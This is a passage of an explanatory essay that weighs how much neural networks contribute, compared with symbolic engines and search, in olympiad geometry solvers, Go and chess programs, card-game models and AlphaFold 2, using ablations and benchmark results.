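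AlphaGeometry's engine could find 14 of the 25 solutions by itself, and the neural network's constructions accounted for the other 11. The engine was also partly new, and adding AR had doubled DD's score. Suggestions from GPT-4, a language model without special training, added only one problem to the engine's 14.

The most important comparison is with the human-designed heuristics, which are hand-written rules for adding points. For example, if OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, one rule extends the line AO beyond O by the same length. The team gave the version with these rules 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half per problem to match AlphaGeometry's computing power, and it still solved seven fewer problems than AlphaGeometry. AlphaGeometry stayed ahead, with 21 problems solved, when its search kept only 8 sequences instead of 512, or when the team trained its network on a fifth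 of the data.

The network made less difference on easier problems. On a set of 231 problems that included textbook exercises and famous theorems, AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% and the heuristics solved 92.2%.

The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) says that AlphaGeometry's design allows it to "significantly outperform heuristic-based systems." That is accurate for the heuristics in the table, but other researchers soon found stronger substitutes. This matters because an ablation compares a part with a particular substitute, and a weak substitute makes the part look more valuable than it is.

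### Stronger rivals without a network

Wu's method, which the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, avoids the search for auxiliary constructions altogether. It gives every point coordinates, turns the problem into polynomial equations, and checks whether the equation for the conclusion follows from the rest. In the triangle example, B could be at (0, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (x, y). The condition AB = AC becomes

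x² + y² = (x − 1)² + y²

which simplifies to x = ½. A is therefore the same horizontal distance from B and C, so the triangle is symmetrical and its angles at B and C are equal.

Wu's method can in principle settle all 30 problems, but the polynomials can become too large for a computer to handle, and the method doesn't produce a proof that people can read.

Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) retested Wu's method in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* and found that it solved 15 problems instead of 10. On an ordinary laptop, it solved 14 of the 15 in less than five seconds each. The true score might be higher, because the software couldn't express four of the 30 problems.

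They then ran both Wu's method and DD + AR, accepting a solution from either. This solved 21 problems without any neural network, as many as AlphaGeometry solved without pretraining. Within about three months of AlphaGeometry's publication, its lead over the best purely symbolic system had fallen from seven problems to four. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had missed, so the two together solved 27.

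Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, kept AlphaGeometry's general approach but replaced the network with a program that adds random points. Their own version of the DD + AR engine solved 15 problems alone. When the engine got stuck, the program added points and ran it again, making up to 4,096 attempts per problem. This solved 25 problems, the same number DeepMind had reported for AlphaGeometry.

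Their full system, HAGeo, chooses points more carefully and solved 28. It calculates where each possible new point would be in a numerical version of the figure, then looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that falls on an existing circle. These coincidences usually have a geometric explanation, which may be what the proof needs. The heuristics in the 2024 table followed fixed templates instead.

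Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in AlphaGeometry's published proof for Problem 1 of the 2020 IMO. One step assumes, without proof, that three points lie on a line. They therefore credit AlphaGeometry with solving 24 problems instead of 25, and suggest that a programming error may have caused the mistake. Even if a symbolic engine's rules are exact, its proofs are reliable only if the programmers implemented those rules correctly. An IMO gold medalist checked HAGeo's proofs for the 30 problems.

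Thirty problems is a small test, so Duan and colleagues assembled 409 more, with difficulty ratings from users of an olympiad mathematics app:

| Difficulty (1–7) | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 149 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 93 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 36 |
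| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 and above | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 409 | 177 (43.3%) | 204 (49.9%) | 263 (64.3%) | 287 (70.2%) |

HAGeo's best score is 70.2%, but its score of 64.3% is fairer to compare with AlphaGeometry's 43.3%, because the two systems ran their engines a roughly similar number of times to get those scores. Adding random points did better than AlphaGeometry on the easier problems and equally well on the harder ones.

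### How fair the comparison was

HAGeo had several advantages besides its choice of points. Its engine is more than 20 times faster, averaging 1.75 seconds on the 30 IMO problems, compared with 42.77 seconds for AlphaGeometry's on the same machine. Duan and colleagues stopped any engine run after 60 seconds, which probably hurt the slower engine more.

HAGeo also uses a richer language that can refer directly to lines and circles, whereas AlphaGeometry describes a figure entirely through its points. HAGeo's engine can also work with two differently named points that turn out to be the same. Duan and colleagues adapted the 409 problems to AlphaGeometry's format as closely as they could, but this would not have removed the engine's advantage.

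AlphaGeometry had to run on much less hardware than DeepMind had used. To finish in time on a 64-core machine with one graphics processor, it kept only 16 sequences of constructions instead of 512 and searched for 8 rounds instead of 16. In DeepMind's own tests, cutting the number of sequences to 8 lowered the score from 25 to 21. As a rough estimate, a similar proportional loss on the 409 problems would be about 34, less than half of HAGeo's 86-problem lead at 2,048 attempts. The real loss could be larger, because these problems are harder on average than the ones in DeepMind's tests.

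The smaller search doesn't seem to explain the result on the original 30 problems. Duan and colleagues appear to have used AlphaGeometry's published solutions there, which came from DeepMind's full search. That search could try more than 200,000 constructions per problem, but choosing points at random did as well in 4,096 attempts, each adding several points. The remaining explanations are that the engines differed in some important way, or that the network's choices weren't much better than random ones.

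A cleaner experiment would keep the engine, language and number of attempts the same and change only where the points come from. Duan and colleagues didn't try AlphaGeometry's network with their engine, and DeepMind's table doesn't include random points with AlphaGeometry's engine. It is still unclear how much better the network's points were than random ones.

However, most of these 30 problems can be solved without a neural network. That weakens the case for AlphaGeometry as a triumph of deep learning, though AlphaGeometry still shows that a network can learn to choose useful points. It also weakens Marcus's reading of the system as a victory for hybrids, because a symbolic program with no network did at least as well.

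Networks may still be necessary for harder problems. Duan and colleagues consider most of the original 30 problems fairly easy, with an average difficulty of 2.85, compared with 3.47 for their 409. Of the 65 problems rated 5 or above, HAGeo solved only 9, even with 8,192 attempts. Duan and colleagues did not test any of the stronger systems that use networks on the 409 problems.

### Later systems with networks

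*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that improves every part of the system. Its formal language can express 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%, and its engine is over 300 times faster. It uses several language models based on Gemini's design, trained on about 300 million theorems. It runs several searches at once, which share the facts they prove.

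The team tested AlphaGeometry2 on 50 problems, which cover all the IMO geometry from those years. It solved 42, compared with 27 for AlphaGeometry and an estimated 40.9 for an average gold medalist. Its language couldn't express six of the eight problems it missed. The other two required advanced techniques that the engine lacked.

The engine solved 16 problems alone, leaving 26 that needed constructions from the language models. Using only a model's most likely suggestion, the system solved two of these. With 32 varied suggestions, it solved nine, and the rest required the full search. The network's best guess is therefore usually wrong or incomplete, and much of the system's success comes from trying many guesses quickly.

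Even a barely trained network was useful. After only 250 training steps, one model with the new engine and a simple search solved 27 of the 50 problems, as many as the original AlphaGeometry. A model first trained on general mathematics solved no more problems than one trained only on geometry, although the two produced somewhat different auxiliary points and worked well together.

DeepMind's geometry experts saw "superhuman creativity" in many of AlphaGeometry2's solutions. Their first example is the geometry problem from the 2024 IMO, which the system solved within 30 seconds by adding one point, the foot of the perpendicular from corner A of a triangle to the line that bisects the angle at B. HAGeo has a rule for finding points like this, and Duan and colleagues illustrate it with the same construction, but with A and B swapped. HAGeo also solved the 2024 problem in under 20 seconds, though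 it may have used a different point. Evidently, a simple rule can produce a construction that looks creative to an expert.

TongGeometry, a system from Beijing, provides better evidence for the value of a neural network. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*. It uses two networks, one to suggest constructions and another to estimate how many steps remain. Its engine alone solved 18 of the 30 problems, and the full system solved all 30 on a single consumer-grade machine.

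The networks made an even bigger difference on 225 other olympiad problems. TongGeometry's engine alone solved 101, compared with 102 for the complete AlphaGeometry. Adding the network that suggests constructions raised TongGeometry's total to 177, and adding the second network raised it to 183.

This is a large gain over a strong engine, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers took the test problems from a collection whose statistics had also guided how they created the training data, although they excluded the problems themselves. They also didn't compare the networks with random points or with rules like HAGeo's.

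InternGeometry uses a language model more fully. Zhao, Shen and colleagues built it from InternThinker-32B, an existing model with 32 billion weights (*Achieving Olympia-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). At each turn, the model reasons in ordinary language and then either adds a construction or proposes an intermediate statement for a symbolic engine to prove. It reads the engine's response and tries again, for up to 200 turns. A separate program condenses the earlier turns so the model can keep track of them.

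With 256 attempts at each problem, InternGeometry solved 44 of the 50. These were the 42 that AlphaGeometry2 had solved and the two it had attempted without success. Counting a problem as solved after one success in 256 attempts is reasonable here because the engine checks every proof, so nobody has to pick out the correct one.

The researchers used reinforcement learning and adjusted the difficulty of the practice problems to suit the model. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the average strength of the signal it learns from is

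2√(p(1 − p))

This value is zero when the model always succeeds or always fails, 0.6 when it succeeds one time in ten, and 1 when it succeeds half the time. The training program therefore made the problems harder when the success rate rose above half and easier when it fell below.

The model solved 22 of the 50 test problems before this stage and 44 after it. It solved 29 when trained only on easy problems and 24 when trained only on hard ones. The engine was the same each time, so the improvement came from what the network had learned. When the model could not propose intermediate statements, it solved only 35. HAGeo's method of choosing points has no equivalent of this ability.

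Zhao and colleagues emphasize that they needed only 13,000 training examples, about 0.004% of AlphaGeometry2's, but this leaves out what InternThinker had learned beforehand. InternGeometry's engine also had more theorems than the public engines it was based on, and they don't say how many problems the engine could solve alone. Their results show that training helped the network a great deal, but not how much of the final score depends on having a network.

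### General models without an engine

InternGeometry is still a specialist, despite its origins, because its developers trained it for geometry and gave it a geometry engine. General models did very badly without that help. Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview on the 30 IMO problems in ordinary language, and neither solved any. Of the 225 other problems, GPT-4o solved two and o1-preview solved six. The researchers counted a few of these as solved even though the model had been asked to prove a well-known theorem and simply assumed it was true. Chervonyi and colleagues reported in February 2025 that OpenAI's o1 and a reasoning version of Gemini solved none of the 50 problems.

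These scores are badly out of date, but no one seems to have published a newer test of general models working without an engine on the same 50 problems. Such a test would be hard to interpret, because current models could have seen the solutions during training.

Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO was a new geometry problem. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model wrote their proofs for the contest entirely in natural language and received full credit for five problems each. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) indicates that they missed only Problem 6, so both must have solved Problem 2. This is only one problem, and both models had specialized training, but it is good evidence that a network can prove an olympiad geometry theorem without a symbolic engine.

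*LeanGeo* (2025) gave language models a library of geometry theorems in Lean and tested whether they could write formal proofs that Lean would accept. None of the models solved any of the 62 olympiad-level problems. A model can fail this test because it can't work out the geometry or because it can't express its argument in an unfamiliar formal language, so these failures don't contradict the contest results.

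HAGeo solved the 2025 contest problem too, in under 20 seconds and without a network, but the problem first had to be translated into HAGeo's language, which is often difficult. When Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate problems for HAGeo, fewer than 20% passed their numerical checks without manual correction. Gemini correctly translated 33 of the 44 IMO problems that AlphaGeometry2's language could express. *NL2AGBench* (2026) still calls translation "a key bottleneck" for geometry systems.

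## Board games: engines, search and language models

In olympiad geometry, randomly chosen points did about as well as the ones AlphaGeometry's network chose. Board games provide much stronger evidence for neural networks. DeepMind measured how well AlphaGo Zero's network plays without search, and researchers later built a strong chess program that doesn't search during a game. How much of this success to credit to the networks is still debatable, because a network may have learned to play from a search it no longer uses.

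### How AlphaGo Zero learns

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a training loop between a network and a tree search. The network, like AlphaZero's, rates each move and predicts the result on a scale from −1 to +1. The search usually finds stronger moves than the network would pick alone, and training teaches the network to suggest those moves and to predict who won. The improved network then makes the next search better.

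Each search runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts from the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined yet. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update its opinion of every move along the way. At each position s, the simulation follows the move a with the highest total of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √ΣN ÷ (1 + N(s, a))

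Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move. P is the probability the network gave the move. N is how many times the search has tried it, ΣN is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. The term after the plus sign is large when the network gave the move a high probability and the search has rarely tried it.

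Suppose a position has three legal moves, the search has tried them 16 times in total, and c is 1. The square root of 16 is 4, so the invented numbers below give these totals:

| Move | Network's probability (P) | Tries (N) | Average value (Q) | Exploration part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 4 ÷ 11 = 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.3 × 4 ÷ 6 = 0.20 | 0.40 |
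| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.1 × 4 ÷ 2 = 0.20 | 0.10 |

The simulation follows B because B has led to better positions so far, even though the network rated A higher. Suppose this simulation reaches a position worth −0.4 to the player choosing the move. B's average drops to (5 × 0.2 − 0.4) ÷ 6 = 0.1 and its total to 0.28, so the next simulation follows A.

If the search stopped at this point, it would have tried the moves 10, 6 and 1 times, or 59%, 35% and 6% of the total. The network had given them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, so training would slightly raise its probability for B and lower its probability for C. Each correction is tiny, but AlphaGo Zero could make one for every position in millions of games.

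For the first 30 moves of each training game, the program picked moves in proportion to how often the search had tried them, so that training covered varied positions. Each new version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far and had to win more than 55% of them before it was used to generate training games.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. This network correctly predicted 54% of professionals' moves, compared with 49% for the self-taught network. However, the self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training, so predicting experts' moves more accurately did not mean playing better.

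### What each version dropped

The original AlphaGo contained much more human help than its successors. Besides learning from expert games, it received hand-designed descriptions of the board, and it judged positions partly through rollouts, which are quick, rough games played to the end. Later versions removed these parts one after another:

| System | Built-in parts dropped | Built-in parts kept |
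|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | | Expert games, hand-designed board features, rollouts, board symmetry, rules, tree search |
| AlphaGo Zero | Expert games, hand-designed features, rollouts | Board symmetry, rules, tree search |
| AlphaZero | Board symmetry, search settings tuned for one game | Rules, tree search |
| MuZero | Rules inside the search | Legal moves in the current position, tree search |

Removing the human games, hand-designed features and rollouts didn't make the programs weaker. AlphaGo Zero, which used none of them, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master was an intermediate version with the same network design and search algorithm, but it started from human games and kept the hand-designed features and rollouts. AlphaZero won 60 of its 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. In shogi, AlphaZero won 90 games and lost 8 against Elmo, the 2017 computer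 champion.

AlphaZero succeeded at shogi and chess even though convolution suits them less well than Go. As Silver and colleagues point out in the AlphaZero paper, the same shape of stones follows the same rules anywhere on a Go board. In chess, a pawn's options depend on its rank, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero, now uses a transformer that treats each square like a word in a sentence, according to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. That makes convolution look less essential than Marcus thought, although his prediction was about Go.

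MuZero goes furthest. AlphaZero's search consults the rules to work out the position after each move, to exclude illegal moves and to recognize the end of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all of this with a network that learns to predict what matters:

1. One part, h, turns the recent board positions (or video game screens) into a list of numbers, the internal state: s⁰ = h(observations).
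2. For each move a that the search wants to try, another part, g, predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state: (r, s¹) = g(s⁰, a).
3. A third part, f, returns move probabilities and a value for the new state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board: (**p**, v) = f(s¹).

The search repeats steps 2 and 3 to look further ahead. The internal state does not have to resemble a board, because the network is trained only to predict rewards, results and the moves that the search favors. The network soon stops suggesting illegal moves, because they never occur in the games it learns from.

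MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It set a new record on the 57 Atari games, beating the previous best system on 42 of them. In Go, it searched for only about 0.1 seconds per move during training, but when given up to 10 seconds it played as well as a search that used the real rules. Its learned version of Go was evidently accurate enough for searches much longer than those used in training.

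DeepMind never managed to drop tree search in this series. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that methods that learn without planning were still far behind in games like chess and Go. This gives some support to Marcus's suspicion that DeepMind's early Atari system would have failed at Go.

### How much the network contributes

The AlphaGo Zero team entered the raw network in a tournament against complete programs. It simply played the move to which it gave the highest probability, with no look-ahead. Elo ratings turn the gap between two players into an expected score:

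expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D ÷ 400))

D is how many points the opponent is ahead. (The paper prints e where this formula has 10, but it also says that a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning, which fits only the version with 10.) The raw network's rating was 3,055, so its expected scores are:

| Opponent | Rating | Gap | Raw network's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3,144 | 89 | 37% |
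| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 | 684 | 2% |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 1,803 | About 1 win in 32,000 games |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | 2,130 | About 1 win in 211,000 games |

The formula works well for moderate gaps. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master predicts a score of 87%, close to the 89% it got in their match. The 1 in 211,000 figure is not meant to be taken literally, since checking it would require an impractical number of games, but it shows that the network without search would lose almost every game to the same network with search.

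People who credit the combination can reasonably cite this as their best number, but the same table also supports the other side. The raw network was only slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan, which used rollouts, a tree search and 176 graphics processors. A network that picks its move after evaluating the board once was therefore probably playing at about professional level.

DeepMind also tested different networks with the same search and training data. Switching from AlphaGo Lee's plain convolutional design to a residual one, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, gained over 600 Elo points. Combining the move and value networks into one gained about 600 more. A 600-point lead predicts a score of 97%, so a better network can greatly improve play even when the search doesn't change. But engineers chose both designs, so the gain reflects both their ingenuity and what the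 network learned.

AlphaZero's strength can't be divided into separate contributions from its network and its search, because the value of each depends on the other. Silver and colleagues explain that conventional chess engines assume each side plays its best reply, so one badly misjudged position can determine the choice of move. Neural networks occasionally misjudge a position badly, and chess programs that used one in a conventional search had never been able to compete with programs that used faster, hand-written evaluations. AlphaZero's search averages over many positions, which lets such errors cancel out. But earlier programs that used this kind of search without a strong network were also much weaker than conventional engines.

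Experiments with AlphaZero-style players on a simpler board game suggest a somewhat larger role for the network. As the players trained, they judged positions more accurately and planned further ahead. Both changes made them stronger, but better move suggestions from the network made the biggest difference. Better suggestions also helped the players plan further ahead, because the search has fewer moves to explore when the network strongly favors a few. Planning depth mattered less late in training.

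Testing a network without search can also underestimate how well it could play alone if it were trained differently. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's performance "drops considerably" without search, and that its network sometimes picks a winning move while predicting a loss. A modified training method made the network significantly stronger on its own. With search, both versions played optimally, which hid the difference between them. AlphaZero's training produces a network good enough to guide a search, but does little to make it play well without one.

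### Grandmaster chess without search

Chess seemed to be the game where look-ahead mattered most. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) tried to play it without look-ahead. They took 530 million positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 rate every legal move in each position. The 15 billion ratings would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years to produce.

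"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" describes transformers with up to 270 million weights, trained to predict the chess engine Stockfish's ratings of moves. During a game, the network rates each legal move and the program plays the best one, without examining any replies. The largest model reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved difficult chess puzzles and handled positions that it had not seen in training, so it can't simply have memorized answers for the 530 million positions in its training data.

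This refutes the claim that a network needs a search procedure to play grandmaster chess, which AlphaZero had left untested.

Supporters of hybrids can answer that the network still depended on search, because search helped produce its training data. Every rating came from Stockfish, which combines a network with search, and the trained network remained weaker than Stockfish. Nobody could have made this training set without decades of work on chess search. The answer is fair, and it also applies to AlphaGo Zero's raw network, which learned from the results of tree searches. Even a network trained only on human games would learn from players who had looked ahead before they moved. The experiment therefore shows that a network can play strong chess without search, but leaves open whether it can learn to do so without any search in its training.

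The rating of 2,895 is probably not the limit for networks playing without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), about another chess transformer, notes that Ruoss and colleagues were trying to reproduce a search-based program's judgments, not to build the strongest possible player. But engines that search are still the strongest. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero from an April 2026 list of computer engines. These ratings are not directly comparable with 2,895, because they come from slower games between programs, while the 2,895 came from fast games against people.

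A network without a search procedure may still look ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* finds that Leela's network learned to represent the best moves for later in the game without being programmed to, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on them. For example, its activity on the squares involved in those future moves has an unusually large effect on the move it picks.

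If the finding holds up more widely, it weakens both the argument that look-ahead has to come from a hand-written procedure and the argument that strong play without a search procedure shows planning is unnecessary. The network may have learned to do limited planning itself, which Marcus could call a learned hybrid.

### The circular groups that beat Go programs

A program's high rating is based on its results against the opponents it has played. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) describes opponents that exploit weaknesses in KataGo, the open-source Go program. These opponents don't need to play Go well in general, because they only have to find positions that KataGo handles badly.

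One of these attacks exploits the rule that a group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it has at least one liberty, which is an empty point next to it. According to *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, the attack makes KataGo misjudge how many liberties a large circular group has and captures the group "without the model noticing". The attack also works to some extent against Leela Zero, another open-source program, so the weakness is less likely to be an accident of how KataGo was trained.

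Beginners learn to count liberties, so it's strange for a superhuman player to get it wrong. Training AlphaGo Zero had already shown that a network may learn Go in a different order from people. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences before it understood ladders, which are chases across the board that people learn in their first lessons. Ladders and large circular groups both require following stones over a long distance, which might be harder for networks built from small local filters. This is speculation, and *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* treats the mechanism behind the attack as an open question.

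If conquering Go meant beating the best human players, AlphaGo did so, and the attack does not change that. But it does show that KataGo had not mastered the game, if mastery means playing soundly in every position. The attack also fits Marcus's complaint that networks fail in situations unlike their training, assuming that the groups it exploits are rare in games that a program plays against itself.

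Tree search does not always correct a network's mistakes, because it relies on the network to judge the positions it reaches. If the network misjudges a doomed group in all of them, searching further ahead may only repeat the mistake until the capture is very close. A short hand-written routine can count liberties perfectly, which is an argument for adding symbolic parts, but engineers first have to know which mistake to guard against.

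### General language models at chess

General language models are much worse at chess than specialized engines. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, no known language model had reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words as of April 2026. The paper names OpenAI's o3 as the best reasoning model at chess because it won an exhibition that Kaggle, Google's data science platform, held with Google DeepMind in August 2025. That win showed that o3 was better than the other language models there, but not that it was close to Stockfish's level.

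The evidence is a little old, because companies have released much stronger general models since o3, and some of them may play better chess. But more than eight years after AlphaZero mastered the game, no published result appears to show a general model playing close to engine level without an engine's help.

The design of language models doesn't prevent them from playing chess well. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained is also a transformer, and with 270 million weights it is tiny compared with leading language models. It plays far better because it learned from billions of expert ratings of chess moves, whereas a language model learns about chess mostly from what people have written. The comparison refutes the claim that transformers can't play chess, but nobody has yet refuted the claim that general models can't play like engines.

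Part of the gap also comes from help the specialists receive. A language model may have to reconstruct the board from a list of moves in text, and if it loses track of a piece, it can suggest an illegal move. AlphaZero's network could also assign probability to illegal moves, but DeepMind's program set those probabilities to zero before the search used them. Even MuZero gets a list of the legal moves in the current position. For a fair test of a language model, the report should therefore include whether the model received the board and the legal moves, and what happened when it tried an illegal one.

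A language model's chess rating measures its own playing ability only if the model chooses its moves itself. A model that always followed Stockfish's advice would play as well as Stockfish, whatever its own ability. Writing a new chess program and then playing with it would be more impressive, but mainly as evidence of programming ability.

General models have been tested less on Go than on chess, so it's harder to say how well they play it. Their chess results give little reason to expect that they come close to KataGo without special training.

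### Card games and fine-tuned models

Card games add hidden information, since players can't see one another's hands. MuZero doesn't directly handle such games, although other purpose-built programs had already beaten top professionals at poker. Most tests of language models at card games have used prompting alone. Researchers explain the rules and the situation in the prompt, and the model has to rely on its existing training.

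Wei Wang, Bie and colleagues (2025) trained general language models to play card games in *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* They used models with 7 to 9 billion weights from the Qwen, Llama and GLM families, along with other sizes of Qwen. For the three hardest games, each model learned from a million examples of good play. The examples came from strong specialized programs for DouDizhu and Guandan, two popular Chinese games, and from expert human players for Riichi Mahjong, which uses tiles instead of cards.

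As training went on, the models' results in DouDizhu and Guandan approached those of the programs that had taught them. In mahjong, they played about as well as a strong specialized program. One trained language model could also play all three roles in DouDizhu, while the specialized program uses a separate network for each.

These results are better than any language model has had in chess through reasoning, but the tests were easier in some ways. Every prompt listed the legal moves. In DouDizhu and Guandan, the opponents followed simple hand-written rules, so a good score against them doesn't show how a model would do against an expert. The Guandan results come from only 20 games and the mahjong results from 50. The models were also noticeably weaker as farmers in DouDizhu, where two farmers play against a landlord. Wei Wang and colleagues suspect the cause was the training data, which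 included both farmers' moves whenever the pair won, even if one of them had played badly.

The poker results are even weaker evidence about expert play. The models learned three versions of Hold'em, including a simplified game with a six-card deck, from programs that the researchers had trained for the purpose. Their opponents in the training games played at random, and learning to beat a random player is not comparable to beating a professional.

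Fine-tuning also makes these models less clearly general. The models learn to reproduce a specialist's answers, as in Ruoss and colleagues' work on chess. Wei Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered the models' scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, though mixing in some ordinary instruction data limited the loss. When they trained one model on all eight games, learning one game improved play in games with similar rules and worsened it in games with dissimilar rules.

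## Protein structure: learned prediction and built-in biology

DeepMind's Go programs did not get weaker when their designers removed human knowledge. For proteins, however, DeepMind built a lot of biology and geometry into AlphaFold 2, which beat every rival by a wide margin. Later networks dropped many of these built-in parts and still predict structures well, so the parts were useful but not all of them were necessary. General language models remain far behind specialized networks at predicting protein structure.

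### From a string of letters to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are twenty common kinds, so biologists write it as a string of letters. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* illustrates why the folded shape matters with the example of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. Myoglobin has a small pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule, and the pocket's shape lets the iron pick up and release oxygen. A structure predictor has to work out where the atoms go from the letters alone.

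AlphaFold 2 doesn't simulate the folding process. Jumper and colleagues describe a program that works as follows:

1. Conventional software searches databases for proteins with related sequences and lines them up in a table. Each row is a protein, and each column holds the matching position in all of them. Biologists call this table a multiple sequence alignment. The software also looks for known structures of related proteins, called templates.
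2. The main part of the network, the Evoformer, works on two tables. One represents the aligned sequences. The other has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the target protein and represents how the two are related in space. Information passes back and forth between the tables through 48 blocks of layers.
3. A structure module turns the results into positions. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece that can move and rotate independently of its neighbors. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves them into place step by step.
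4. The program feeds its output back into the network and repeats the process, for four passes in total.
5. A conventional physics program nudges the atoms to remove chemically impossible details.

The alignment is useful because amino acids that touch tend to evolve together. Suppose position 12 has a positive charge and position 80 a negative one, but in some related species both charges are reversed. A change at only one position would have turned an attraction into a repulsion, so the paired change suggests that the two positions are in contact. During training, DeepMind hid some letters of the alignment and made the network fill them in, which rewarded it for learning how positions vary together. DeepMind didn't program a formula for finding these patterns.

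The pair table has to describe an object that can exist in three dimensions. For any three amino acids i, j and k, the distances d must satisfy

d(i, k) ≤ d(i, j) + d(j, k)

If residue i is 5 ångströms from residue j, and j is 6 from residue k, then i and k can be at most 11 apart. The Evoformer therefore updates the entry for each pair of residues using the other two sides of each triangle containing that pair. These updates make it easy for the network to learn to satisfy the triangle inequality, but they don't enforce it.

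### The result at CASP14

The main score at CASP, the blind contest, is GDT_TS. After laying the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as possible, the assessors calculate

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of their correct positions, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. A prediction with 70%, 90%, 100% and 100% would score 90.

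AlphaFold 2's median score in 2020 was 92.4, which Lupas and colleagues say is in the range expected of structures measured by experiment. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, so most details were right. The best models from other groups scored below 60 on these proteins and got only the overall arrangement right. The assessors at first knew AlphaFold 2 only as group 427, and one of them, Nick Grishin, remarked that the group was either close to solving the folding problem or had "cheated somehow".

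Jumper and colleagues also report the error for all atoms, including the side chains that stick out from the protein's backbone. The median error was 1.5 ångströms, compared with 3.5 for the best alternative.

CASP14 covered only 87 protein domains, so DeepMind ran a larger test on structures released after it collected its training data. The median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms across 3,144 chains for which a search found no training structure with more than 40% of its sequence in common. This is good evidence that AlphaFold 2 wasn't just copying the structures of close relatives, although proteins that share much less than 40% of their sequence can still have similar shapes.

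### What the network learned and what DeepMind supplied

| Part | Where it came from | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Related sequences | Databases and conventional search software | Accuracy drops substantially below about 30 sequences and improves little above 100 |
| Templates | Laboratory structures | DeepMind trained some of its five final models without them |
| Triangle updates | Designed by DeepMind, with learned weights | Either of the two kinds gives accurate structures alone, and both together do better |
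| Repeated passes | Designed by DeepMind | A marked improvement |
| Patterns of joint variation | Learned from alignments | No separate figure |
| Hydrogen bonds | Learned from known structures, with no hand-written score for them | No separate figure |
| Final physical adjustment | Hand-written equations | None |

Jumper and colleagues conclude from their ablations that many different mechanisms contributed to the accuracy, so no single trick explains the result.

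One AlphaFold 2 experiment shows how an ablation can mislead. The system searched two large databases that included sequences from environmental samples, such as soil. Removing one database lowered the average score at CASP14 by 0.4 points, and removing the other lowered it by 0.7. Removing both lowered it by 6.1 points, because each database could largely make up for the loss of the other. The separate removals therefore understated how much the databases mattered. With both removed, the scores for most proteins hardly changed, while a few changed by more than 20 points.

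The network also produced some of its own training data. DeepMind trained a first version on laboratory structures, used it to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, and then trained a new network from scratch on both, with predictions making up three-quarters of the examples. According to Jumper and colleagues, adding the predictions improved accuracy considerably, although the network could reach high accuracy using laboratory structures alone.

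"Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold" argues that building in geometry let the network learn far more efficiently from the limited number of known structures. This leaves open whether a plainer network could do as well with more data.

### Is any of it symbolic?

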